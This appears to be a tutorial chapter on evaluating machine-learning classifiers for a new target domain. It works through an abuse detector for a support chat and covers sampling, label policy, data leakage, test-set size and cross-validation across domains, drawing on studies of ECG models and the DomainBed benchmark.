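The other weakness is more basic. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. Although nobody can list everything a customer might type, a tester can define the population by specifying how to draw an example from it, such as "a random message that a customer sent through the chat window in March".

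### The domain as part of the claim

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when people compare systems without comparing their domains. Their main example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated cars reported their mileage and how often the system disengaged. The state did not intend the reports as a ranking. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate may reflect easy roads rather than a good system.

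Ranking companies by their overall disengagement rate could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Company X has 2 disengagements per 1,000 miles in cities and 0.2 on motorways, while Company Y has 3 and 0.3. If X does 90% of its driving in cities and Y only 10%, their overall rates are 1.82 and 0.57, so Y looks about three times as good even though it is worse in both places.

US federal crash reports also give crash counts without the miles driven, several reports may describe one crash, and companies differ in how much they learn about crashes. A study of 7.14 million Waymo miles without a human driver did better because it had the mileage and compared crash rates with human benchmarks. Lin and colleagues say the result still depends on whether the benchmarks match the roads and conditions in which Waymo operated. Only Waymo had the detailed mileage data, so the best-informed evaluator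 had a stake in the result.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the domain is "part of the claim itself" rather than a qualification to add later. They propose an "evaluation contract" that states the capability, the opportunities for failure, the deployment domain, how events enter the data, and who controls the data and the comparison. To write it, the evaluator starts from the decision to be made and works back to the evidence needed.

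Lin and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they test no contract in practice, and they leave open how well the idea transfers beyond driving. But their argument about domains needs little empirical support, since it follows from the arithmetic of weighted averages. Their point about how events enter the data also applies easily beyond driving. If support agents can report abuse with a button, a fall in reports after the classifier's launch could be due to less abuse, fewer customers or agents who no longer bother to press it.

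### Average or worst subgroup

When the target domain has subgroups, evaluators need to choose which metric to use to compare models. Ng suggests an average or weighted average over an app's markets, because a single number makes it quick to choose among many models. Koh and colleagues typically use performance on the worst domain. These metrics can favor different models. On the pooled test set, Model A has a lower average error than the other model but a higher worst-group error (20% against 12%).

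The average error rate is the right measure if the company knows what shares of its messages are short and long, and an error does the same harm in either group. The case for using the worst group's error rate is strongest when those shares are uncertain. Model B's average error can't exceed its 12% error on the worse group, whatever the mix of messages, provided its error rate on each group stays the same. Fairness is another reason to use the worst group, since customers who write short messages don't benefit from a low error rate on long ones.

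But the worst-group score is noisy and tends to make a model look worse than it is when there are many small groups. If ten groups each have a true error rate of 10% and 100 test messages, the worst of the ten will show an error rate of about 15% on average, by chance alone. A group may also be hard for every model, perhaps because its labels are unreliable, and the choice of model would then depend mostly on that group without good reason.

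A sensible compromise is to set a minimum standard for every subgroup, then choose the model with the lowest average loss among those that meet it. Ng recommends this approach for running time, accepting any model that responds within 100 milliseconds and then picking the most accurate. If the standard were at most 15% error in each subgroup, Model A would fail on short messages, whatever its average.

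### When the target is disputed or will change

Disputes about labels tend to matter most where models disagree. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators agreed well on the benchmark as a whole, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But on posts where two models disagreed, two annotators judged which model had made the better decision, and their kappa was only 0.27.

If a company has two defensible rules for abuse, it can label the test set under both and compare the scores. Relabelling 4% of messages can move the gap between two models by up to 8 points, because one model's error may rise while the other's falls. A shift that large would erase Model B's lead of 4.7 points. If the same model scores higher under both rules, the company can choose it before settling the dispute. If not, someone with authority over the policy has to choose the rule, because collecting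 more data won't resolve the disagreement.

Rules also change after launch. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and labelled the same posts under an original and a revised policy. The revision changed 10,000 labels. A fine-tuned model's precision, averaged over four levels of risk, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its sensitivity from 76.6% to 65.6%. Lu and colleagues' own system, which compares each post with a library of past decisions, lost less than 2 points on each measure after they updated the library's labels.

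A company that expects such revisions should keep the test messages, date each version of the rule and relabel when the rule changes. A proposal for UN guidance on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, similarly distinguishes between places and rules. A new area with familiar conditions might not require a change to the design domain, but one with different traffic laws would require an amended safety case.

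For shares that may drift, the specification can give a range. If between 60% and 80% of chat messages are short, Model B's error lies between 10.4% and 11.2%, which is lower than Model A's throughout the range. The abuse rate matters more. If it rose from 0.5% to 2%, the precision of the detector described earlier would rise from 8% to 27%. This work need not delay a new project for long. Ng asks teams for a first test set within a week and tells them to replace it quickly if it proves wrong, for example if users upload far more kittens than expected.

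### A specification for the support chat

The company's completed document might look like this. It counts a missed abusive message 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the detector from the precision example would have a weighted error of 69.5 per 1,000 messages, compared with 200 for flagging nothing.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | English messages that customers type into the support chat on the website or phone app, at any hour, during the six months after launch |
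| Unit | One customer message. The classifier receives only that message; annotators also see the conversation up to that point |
| Output and point of use | "Abusive" or "not abusive", before the message reaches an agent. Moderators review every flagged message |
| Labelling rule | Chat policy, version 1. Insults and threats against any person are abusive, including "you people are useless". Complaints and swearing about a product are not |
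| Who labels | Three trained moderators, working separately. The majority decides, and the head of support owns the policy |
| Expected shares | 70% short and 30% long (plausible range for short: 60–80%); 1% abusive (plausible range: 0.5–2%) |
| Main metric | Average cost per 1,000 messages, with 20 for a missed abusive message and 1 for a false alarm |
| Minimum standard | Error rate of at most 15% on short messages and on long messages |
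| Also reported | Sensitivity, precision and error rate, overall and by message length |
| Out of scope | Everything not listed above, including agents' replies, automatic messages, images, voice transcripts and other languages |
| Revision | Relabel the test set whenever the policy changes; check the expected shares every three months |

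## Collecting a target test set and deciding its size

The specification for the support chat describes a population of messages, and the company now needs a sample from it. In this example, the chat has run for a year without a classifier, so the company has logs of everything customers typed.

### Drawing the sample

Sampling starts with a list of every place that holds target inputs, which statisticians call a sampling frame. For the chat, this means the logs of both the website and the phone app, at all hours. Messages that agents reported as abusive are easier to collect, but they include only the abuse that somebody noticed and reported. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies by sampling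 from its logs of what users saw. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

The frame also determines how often each item counts. Pinterest counts views, so a post that a million people saw counts a million times. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues dropped all retweets before sampling, so their scores measure how well detectors perform on tweets as people write them rather than as people read them. In a support chat, counting messages written is nearly the same as counting messages read, because usually only one agent reads each message.

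A simple random sample needs no correction afterward, but it contains few examples of anything rare. About 40 of the 20,000 Kenyan tweets in HateDay (0.2%) were hateful. If 1% of chat messages are abusive, a random sample of 2,500 will contain about 25 abusive ones. A detector's sensitivity of 90%, measured on those 25 messages, has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The alternative is to sample more heavily where abuse is likely, then weight each message by the number of messages it represents. Pinterest does this with risk scores from its existing safety models. An item's chance of selection increases with its views and its risk score, and a small added constant ensures that even low-scoring items can be selected. The scores affect only the chance of selection, and the weights correct for that, so inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

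The estimate of sensitivity can be very imprecise if the company uses the detector it is testing to choose the sample. Out of 100,000 chat messages, the detector from the precision example flags 5,850, including 900 of the 1,000 abusive ones. If the company labels 1,250 flagged and 1,250 unflagged messages, it can estimate the detector's precision to within about 2 points. But only 100 of the 94,150 unflagged messages are abusive, so the sample will probably contain just one or two of them, each representing about 75 messages. If it contains none, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If it contains three, the estimate is 80%. Choosing the sample with a risk score from a different model would help if that score ranks the abuse this detector misses above most other unflagged messages.

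### Labelling by the target's rule

The moderators should label the sample by the chat's own policy, without seeing the classifier's output, and they will need practice first. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label batches of 100 posts until agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the main task that followed, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets.

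When abuse is rare, labelling acceptable messages as abusive damages a test set more than overlooking abuse does. Suppose the moderators recognise every abusive message but also mislabel 1% of the acceptable ones. Since 99% of messages are acceptable, about half of the test messages labelled abusive will actually be acceptable. A detector that catches 90% of real abuse and flags 5% of acceptable messages will then appear to have a sensitivity of 48%. A majority vote among three moderators would cut the mislabelling rate from 1% to 0.03% if they made mistakes independently, but they will probably mislabel some of the same messages.

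Pinterest now uses a large language model for most of the labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Pinterest first checks the model's labels against majority votes of three people. A company that copies this approach should also check whether the labelling model and the classifier make the same mistakes, because the test would count those shared mistakes as correct answers.

### Duplicates and shared users

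Some duplicates belong in a test set. If 5% of chat messages just say "thanks", then 5% of the test messages should too, and deleting the repeats would make the test harder than the real task. But copies created by the company's software, such as a message logged twice, should be removed.

Copies are most harmful when they end up in both the training and the test data. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two detectors with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on the same collection of tweets. The developers of one had tripled every hateful tweet to balance the classes before splitting the data. If 15% of the data go into the test set, a hateful test tweet has at least one copy in the training data with probability 1 − 0.15² ≈ 98%, so a model could label nearly all of them correctly by memorizing their copies. (Arango and colleagues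 give 38%, but that is the chance that a given tweet ends up in both sets, without assuming that it is in the test set.) When Arango and colleagues split the data first and copied only training tweets, the macro-F1 fell from 94.5% to 79.6%.

The other detector's developers used all the tweets and labels, including those in the test set, to learn how to represent words as numbers. Using only the training tweets for this step cut the macro-F1 from 93.1% to 73.1%. A team should therefore set its test data aside before learning anything from the data, including which words or features to use.

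Even the corrected scores depended on users who appeared in both the training and test data. Two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and Arango and colleagues calculated that a classifier could score 87% just by recognising those two. When no user appeared in both sets, the detectors' macro-F1 was 43.9% and 34.9%. The drop from the earlier scores is too large to ignore, although the comparison is loose because this test merged two classes of hate and used only three splits.

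### Random, group and time splits

A random split of pooled data leaks in this way whenever the items come in groups and the model can recognise features that group members share. The effect is often smaller than in the hate speech case. In *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026), a model that recognises activities from motion sensors had a macro-F1 of 0.967 with a random split and 0.935 when each person's data stayed on one side of the split. For leukaemia detection, *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.920 when images were split at random and 0.880 when they were split by patient. Groups can also consist of similar protein fragments. In a random split in *Refnd* (2026), 1,494 test fragments closely resembled a training fragment, while only 231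 fell in the low-similarity group.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain in *Model validation in machine learning* that the right split holds out whatever will be new when the model is in use. If the classifier will mostly see messages from new customers, each customer's messages should all go in either the training set or the test set. Splitting one person's records between the two sets can be right if the model will continue to serve that person. If a chat has both new and returning customers, the two groups can be scored separately and the scores weighted by each group's share of future messages.

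Sometimes what will be new is the period. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tests a model that predicts how soon programmers will delete a line of code. Its concordance, the share of pairs of lines that it ranks in the right order, was 0.83 when the lines were split by file. It fell to about 0.75 when lines added in the same update stayed together, and to 0.72 when the model had to predict a later period. Lines often disappear together, so a model that knows the fate of some can guess the fate of others. Of the lines from one half-year that programmers deleted within a year, 44% went in just 100 deletions. (A split by software project gave the lowest scores, but it measures how well the model transfers to unfamiliar projects.)

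The company trained its classifier on forum posts, news comments and reviews, so a test set of chat messages carries less risk of leakage. It should still check whether any of the customers in the test set also wrote some of the reviews. If it adds chat messages to the training data, it can train on older messages and test on recent ones from other customers. Baygin and colleagues suggest repeating the test with the data split by larger units, such as customers instead of messages. A marked drop in performance means that the first split posed an easier problem.

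### One distribution for development and test data

The company next divides its target sample into a development set and a test set, which should have the same distribution. The cat app's team instead put some of its four markets in one set and the rest in the other, so a score that was lower on the test set than on the development set could mean overfitting, harder test pictures or different ones. Ng notes that only overfitting has an obvious remedy, which is to collect more development data.

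The company would have the same trouble if 20% of its development messages were short but 70% of its test messages were. Model A would have an error rate of 8.0% on the development set and 15.5% on the test set, even if it had not overfit. The team might spend weeks labelling more development messages, but the gap would remain if these had the same mix of lengths.

If the development and test sets match, the likely causes of a gap between their scores are chance and overfitting. Overfitting can occur even if nobody trains on the development set. Suppose the company tests 20 models, each with a true error rate of 10%, on 865 independent development messages. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will have a measured error rate of about 8.1% on average, purely by luck. The test set should reveal this if the company uses it only once. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*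 (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, lists repeated use of development and test sets among the field's recurring problems.

A time split can conflict with this rule, because a development set from September may differ from a test set from October. The company can avoid most of the conflict by taking both sets from the latest period and randomly assigning each customer to one of them. Then only the training data need to be older.

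*Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) shows how much confusion an unclear development set can cause. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained models to judge whether a statement meets a legal requirement. The source domain was data processing agreements under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and the target domain was software requirements under HIPAA, a US law on health data. They compared several ways of selecting source examples for training, including picking those whose embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) were closest to those of the target examples.

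This method did well on the validation set, with an F1 of 0.90 using either 1% or 75% of the source data. Its results on the test set were volatile, and especially poor at 20% and 75%. Another method, which selected examples by how much more likely they were in the target domain, scored 0.97 on validation data and 0.81 on test data when it used 5% of the source data. Even with all the source data and no selection, the F1 fell from 0.84 on validation data to 0.70 on test data.

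The test data came from HIPAA, but the paper does not name the domain of the validation data. It says only that the validation set was separate from the training data and overlapped with the data selection. If the validation data came from the GDPR agreements, they were from the wrong domain, and if they came from HIPAA, the overlap may have made them too easy. So all three of Ng's explanations remain possible. The paper is also inconsistent, calling embedding-based selection the most reliable strategy in its introduction but preferring two other methods in its conclusion.

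### How many messages?

For a random sample of independent messages, the number needed to measure an error rate p to within d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Measuring an error rate of 10% to within 2 points takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 messages. The sizes of the population and the training set hardly matter, so the old habit of testing on 30% of the data can give far too few messages or far too many.

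Messages from the same customer are not independent. Someone who writes in heavy slang may confuse the classifier again and again. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how similar the classifier's errors are within one customer's messages, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for complete similarity. With m messages from each customer, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

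With 20 messages per customer and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The company then needs about 2,500 messages from 125 customers to get the precision of 865 independent ones. The trade-off looks like this for ρ = 0.1:

| Messages per customer | Design effect | Messages needed | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 865 | 865 |
| 5 | 1.4 | about 1,210 | about 240 |
| 20 | 2.9 | about 2,500 | about 125 |
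| 100 | 10.9 | about 9,430 | about 94 |

Labelling more messages per customer soon stops helping. Even with unlimited messages from each, the company would need at least 87 customers. If it has logs from thousands of customers, it can minimize labelling by using one message from each.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. The average correlation within a rule was 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 points to 7.5, which is too wide to separate the three leading models. A company can estimate ρ from a small pilot sample.

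Once the results are in, the company can calculate the margin of error without knowing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

SE₀ is the standard error for independent messages, s_i is the loss on message i, and s̄ is the average loss. The sum covers every ordered pair of different messages from the same customer. If the model tends to get a customer's messages all right or all wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. The method tends to understate the standard error when there are few groups, which here are customers. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and 125 customers is well above that.

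The 2,500 messages would also be enough to check the minimum standard of at most 15% error on short and long messages. The 1,750 short messages, 14 per customer, have a design effect of 2.3. Model B's 12% error on them would have a margin of about 2.3 percentage points, so the upper end would be below 15%.

### Can 10,000 examples detect a 0.1-point gain?

Ng writes that a development set of 10,000 examples gives a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 90.0% to 90.1% accuracy. When two models are tested on the same n items, only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If these items make up a share q of the test set, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(q/n).

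Suppose the models disagree in this way on 1% of items. The standard error is then √(0.01/10,000) = 0.001, or 0.1 points, as large as the improvement. The better model would come out ahead about 84% of the time, which may be what Ng means by a good chance. (He says most teams don't bother with significance tests.) But the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 78,000 examples.

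Ng's claim is more accurate when the two models are nearly identical. If they disagree on only 0.1% of items and the new model is right on all of those, the standard error is 0.03 points and 10,000 examples are enough, but that is far too few for comparing very different models.

Small test sets also exaggerate the gains they detect, as Dhar and colleagues note. In the 1% example, a gain has to reach about 0.2 points to be significant, so every significant gain would look at least about twice as large as the true one.

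Models A and B are much easier to tell apart. Their error rates in the chat differ by 4.7 points. If their mistakes are independent among messages of the same length, they disagree on about 23% of messages. With 2,500 messages and a design effect of 2.9, the standard error of the difference is then about 1.6 points, so the company should be able to see that Model B is better.

### Evaluation without fresh samples

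Fresh test data may be hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. Talwar (2026) asks when an evaluator can do without such data in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*. In the paper's setup, Lauren builds a model and Evelyn evaluates it. Both have the same n labelled examples, drawn independently from the target distribution. Lauren can use them however she likes, and can even have the model memorise them. Evelyn sees only the model's outputs on those examples and must estimate its average score over the whole distribution.

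The answer depends on how concentrated the distribution is. Let a_t be the probability that a random input is not among the t most likely inputs. The distribution is amenable if a_t approaches zero as t grows. In a collection of Reddit posts that Talwar cites, the 1,000 most common words account for nearly three-quarters of all the words used, so a_t is a little over 0.25 at t = 1,000. It falls to about 0.07 at 10,000 words and 0.01 at 100,000.

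Talwar proves that, leaving aside trivial cases, Evelyn's error can shrink to zero with more examples if and only if the distribution is amenable. Amenability is necessary because two models can both be right on all n examples while one is right and the other wrong on every other input. Evelyn sees the same outputs from both, so she must give them the same estimate. If 60% of future inputs differ from every example in her sample, the models' true error rates differ by 60 points, and her estimate is at least 30 points off for one of them.

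If the distribution is amenable, a large enough sample contains nearly every input that matters, and users will get the model's answers to those inputs even if the answers are memorised. In Talwar's example, many users of a transit agency's chatbot will ask "How much is a monthly pass?", so a test should include the question even if it appears many times in the training data.

Any distribution over text messages is technically amenable, because there are only countably many possible messages. In practice, the speed at which a_t falls matters, and it probably falls slowly for customers' free text, which varies so much. Even in a favourable case, reusing old examples takes far more data than collecting fresh ones. With only 1,000 possible inputs and a yes-or-no label, Talwar's bound requires about 4 million old examples to guarantee an estimate within 6 points with 90% confidence, while fewer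 than 200 fresh examples would be enough. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the model's errors occur where they are hardest to detect, and ordinary models may be much easier to evaluate.

Talwar also considers giving Evelyn fresh unlabelled inputs to run the model on. This helps if the correct labels follow certain mathematical rules, such as one based on whether a particular set of bits contains an odd number of ones, but nobody has found such a rule for abuse. The theory also assumes a fixed distribution, so a good estimate for forum posts would not apply to the chat. The company is better off labelling 2,500 fresh chat messages and keeping them out of training.

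### Starting before there are users

A company that has not yet opened its chat can follow Ng's advice to the cat app's team and gather approximate data first. It could invite a few hundred customers to a trial and keep their messages. Employees could also write abusive messages, but these would allow only a rough estimate of sensitivity. They could not be used to estimate precision, because the employees decide how much abuse to write, and their insults may be more obvious than real customers'. The company should replace both kinds of messages with real ones once the chat opens.

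Even after launch, labelled target data may be scarce, and the company will want some for training. Ng imagines that the cat app's team has 10,000 labelled pictures from users and 200,000 from the internet. If the team shuffled them together, about 95% of the development and test pictures would come from the internet. (Ng says 97.6%, apparently because he counts 205,000 internet pictures.) He suggests instead putting 5,000 of the users' pictures in the development and test sets and adding the other 5,000 to the training data.

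A test's precision depends on the number of examples, not their share of the data, so it makes sense to fill the test set first rather than always reserve half. If the company can afford to label 4,000 chat messages from 200 customers, it can reserve 2,500 from 125 customers for the test and use the other 1,500, from the remaining 75 customers, for development and training. Reserving only 30% of the messages for the test would widen the margin of error from 2 points to about 2.9.

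With 500 messages from 25 customers, the margin of error is about 4.5 points even if all the messages go into the test. The company could instead divide the customers into five groups, train on the source data plus four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested on every group. This uses every message for both training and testing, but the score is an average over five models, each trained on slightly less target data than the final model, which remains untested. Baygin and colleagues warn that repeating the procedure with different groupings makes the result depend less on one arbitrary division but adds no new people.

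## Splitting data from several sources when the target is new

Until the company labels some chat messages, it can only work with its 100,000 labelled forum posts, news comments and reviews. It can use them to simulate a new domain by leaving one source out of training and then testing the model on that source.

### Leave-one-domain-out and k-fold cross-validation

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation works like the rotation through five groups of customers, except that the company divides all its messages into k folds at random, regardless of source. With k = 5, each fold contains about 12,000 forum posts, 6,000 news comments and 2,000 reviews, so every model trains on messages from all three sources.

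Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation makes each source a fold. The company trains three models with the same settings, each on two sources, and tests each one on the remaining source. Suppose it uses the settings of Model A, which had an error rate of 8% on the pooled test set. (The invented results below drop the earlier assumption that Model A's error rates on short and long messages are the same everywhere.)

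| Held-out source | Training data | Error on the held-out source |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 30,000 news comments and 10,000 reviews | 13% |
| News comments | 60,000 forum posts and 10,000 reviews | 8% |
| Reviews | 60,000 forum posts and 30,000 news comments | 15% |

The average is 12%, 1.5 times the pooled score. With either method, the company would then train its final model on all 100,000 messages.

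The right method depends on where the model will be used. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) consider k-fold suitable when several hospitals develop a model for their own use. They prefer leave-one-domain-out, which they call leave-source-out, when the model will be used at a hospital that supplied no training data.

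Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that the method assumes the sources and the target all come from one population of domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that population. It is doubtful that the company's domains come from one population, because forum posts, news comments and reviews are all public writing, while a support chat is a private conversation with an employee. If the chat differs from the three sources more than they differ from one another, the estimate of 12% is probably too low.

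It could also be too high, because each of the three models trained on one source fewer than the final model will. Holding out the forum posts, for example, removes 60% of the company's training data. K-fold has a milder form of this problem, which the company can reduce by using ten folds instead of five, so that each model trains on 90% of the data instead of 80%. Leinonen and colleagues point out that this isn't possible here, because more folds would require more sources.

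The company can check how much the smaller training set matters by training a model on a random 40,000 messages from the pool and testing it on the rest. If that model's error rate is 10% instead of 8%, about 2 percentage points of the 13% error rate on forum posts probably come from having less data. This check doesn't measure the effect of losing variety, because the random sample still includes all three sources.

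### Why the number of domains limits precision

The company has tested on 100,000 messages, but it has tried only three domains. If the domains are independent draws and each supplies m test messages, the variance of the average over k domains is approximately

(τ² + σ²/m) / k

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across domains, and σ²/m is the variance from testing on only m messages in each domain. Labelling more messages per domain reduces σ²/m but does not change τ². Similarly, labelling more messages from each customer in the test set soon stopped helping.

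In the example, the three error rates have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so their average has a standard error of 2.1 points. With only three results, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, which gives a range of 3% to 21%. By contrast, the 10,000 reviews alone pin down the error on reviews to within about 0.7 points. The company would need around 15 domains with the same spread to know the average to within 2 points. (All this is approximate, partly because the models share training data.)

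Even if the company knew the average error rate over all domains exactly, it could not predict the rate on the chat precisely. If that average were 12% and the standard deviation 3.6 points, the error rate in a single new domain could easily be anywhere from 5% to 19%. The company should therefore look at the three separate results as well as their average.

### ECG recordings from five sources

Leinonen and colleagues tested how well both methods predict performance at a new source. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from five sources in China, the US and Europe. The task was to assign each recording up to 17 labels, such as atrial fibrillation or a normal rhythm. The models were a residual neural network (ResNet), a transformer, logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

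They set one source aside as the "new hospital" and used the other four to estimate how well a model would perform there. One estimate came from 4-fold cross-validation on the pooled recordings and the other from leave-source-out cross-validation, which also had four folds. Then they trained a model on all four sources, measured its actual performance at the fifth and subtracted this from each estimate. They repeated this with each source as the new hospital.

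The table gives results for macro-AUC, the average of the per-label AUCs. A positive mean error means that the estimates were too optimistic on average. The spread is the standard deviation of the five errors, and the overall error (the root mean square error) combines the mean error and the spread.

| Model | Mean error, 4-fold | Mean error, leave-source-out | Spread, 4-fold | Spread, leave-source-out | Overall error, 4-fold | Overall error, leave-source-out |
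|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.112 | −0.006 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

The 4-fold estimates were too high on average for every model. Leave-source-out removed nearly all of this bias for three models. For the transformer, it replaced an overestimate of 0.040 with an underestimate of 0.030, so the overall error barely changed. The spread was larger under leave-source-out for every model except XGBoost.

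Leinonen and colleagues also computed the micro-AUC, which pools the predictions for all labels before ranking them. The 4-fold estimates were too high by 0.126 for the ResNet, 0.062 for the transformer, 0.180 for logistic regression and 0.088 for XGBoost. The leave-source-out errors, in the same order, were 0.001, −0.022, 0.008 and −0.005. Leave-source-out estimates had a larger spread than 4-fold estimates for all four models this time, but their overall error was still smaller.

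Five test sources are too few to establish that leave-source-out is unbiased. The ResNet's mean error of −0.006 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true bias could easily be 0.1 in either direction. Two other features of the data may make the method look better than it is. Three of the five sources are Chinese, and they supply about 70% of the recordings, so most "new hospitals" had other Chinese sources in the training data. Leinonen and colleagues also excluded a sixth source, from St Petersburg, because it had only 74 recordings, each 30 minutes long, which was sensible but left five sources that were more alike.

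In a separate experiment, they trained on one source at a time and compared a 5-fold estimate from that source with performance at each of the others. Averaged over the five training sources, the macro-AUC estimates were too high by 0.045 to 0.068, depending on the model. The 4-fold estimates from four pooled sources were too high by 0.040 to 0.112. Adding sources to the pool therefore did not make estimates from random splits any more accurate for a new hospital.

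### Choosing a model is a different problem

A test can give inaccurate error estimates for two models and still rank them correctly, as the comparison of Models A and B showed. An unbiased estimate, however, may be too noisy to show which of two similar models is better. The ECG study provides little evidence about ranking because Leinonen and colleagues did not tune their neural networks.

The best-known evidence on choosing models comes from DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare training methods for new domains. It contains seven image datasets, each with several domains. In one called PACS, for example, the domains are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For each training method, they hid one domain, tried 20 random combinations of settings on the others and picked a winner in three ways:

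- by accuracy on held-out images from the pooled source domains;
- by leave-one-domain-out accuracy, after which they retrained the winner on all the source domains;
- by accuracy on labelled images from the hidden domain, which is called oracle selection.

Oracle selection, which chooses models using labeled target data, is unavailable in practice when the target has no labels, but it shows roughly how much accuracy a better choice of model could gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the selected models' accuracy on other images from the domain held out as the target. They repeated this with each domain held out in turn and ran the entire study three times.

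The table shows the average accuracy for plain training, which minimizes the average loss over all source examples without making special use of the domains. It covers the first version of the study and the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published a year later under the same title.

| How they chose the model | 2020, all seven datasets | 2020, without Colored MNIST | 2021, all seven datasets | 2021, without Colored MNIST |
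|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source data | 67.0% | 69.5% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% | 63.2% | 67.6% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 70.7% | 68.7% | 70.5% |

The pooled data did better than leave-one-domain-out by 3.2 points in the first version and 3.4 in the second. Most of this gap comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in two colours. Without it, the gap falls to 0.8 points in the first version and 1.5 in the second. About half of those 1.5 points come from Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animal pictures, where the results varied a lot between runs.

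Colored MNIST shows how leave-one-domain-out can go wrong. The model must classify digits as low or high. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in all three, because the dataset's makers flipped a quarter of the labels.

Suppose the target is the 90% domain. Across the two source domains, 80% and 10%, colour matches the label in about 45% of images, so a model trained on both has to rely mostly on shape. But leave-one-domain-out trains on only one of them at a time. A model that learns to follow colour in the 80% domain gets only 10% right in the 10% domain. A model trained in the 10% domain learns the opposite rule and gets 20% right in the 80% domain. The average accuracy is 15%, so settings that leave the model guessing look far better, because guessing gets 50% right.

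This explanation fits the published figures. Guessing in two target domains and following the colour in the 10% domain would give an average accuracy of (50 + 50 + 10)/3 = 36.7%, the same as the figure reported for leave-one-domain-out. Using shape in two domains and colour in the other would give about 53%, close to the 51.5% reported for pooled data.

Real datasets seldom contain such a trap, but removing one of only two or three sources can still change what a model learns. The settings that work best on the remaining data may therefore work poorly on the full data.

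In the published version, the pooled data gave a higher average than leave-one-domain-out for all fourteen training methods, and for thirteen of them when Colored MNIST was excluded. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still do not recommend pooling as the right way to choose, since oracle selection did better by about 2 points.

The rule for selecting models also affected which training method looked best. With leave-one-domain-out selection, a method called CORAL scored 65.0%, 1.8 points above plain training. With either pooled data or oracle selection, no method's average beat plain training by more than one point. The published paper says this was true under all three rules, but the CORAL result contradicts that.

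*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) notes that researchers rarely report results with leave-one-domain-out selection because it requires so many experiments. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids the method for the same reason, and because it removes much of the training data when there are only two source domains. Where possible, *OoD-Bench* instead selects models using a separate domain that is neither a source nor the target.

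Other researchers have tried to improve on pooled accuracy without holding out a domain. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) adds to the selection score a measure of how far apart the domains are in the model's internal representation. The new score picked better models for nine of twelve training methods on Colored MNIST. On PACS it did so for only seven of twelve, which could easily be chance, and the gains were slight.

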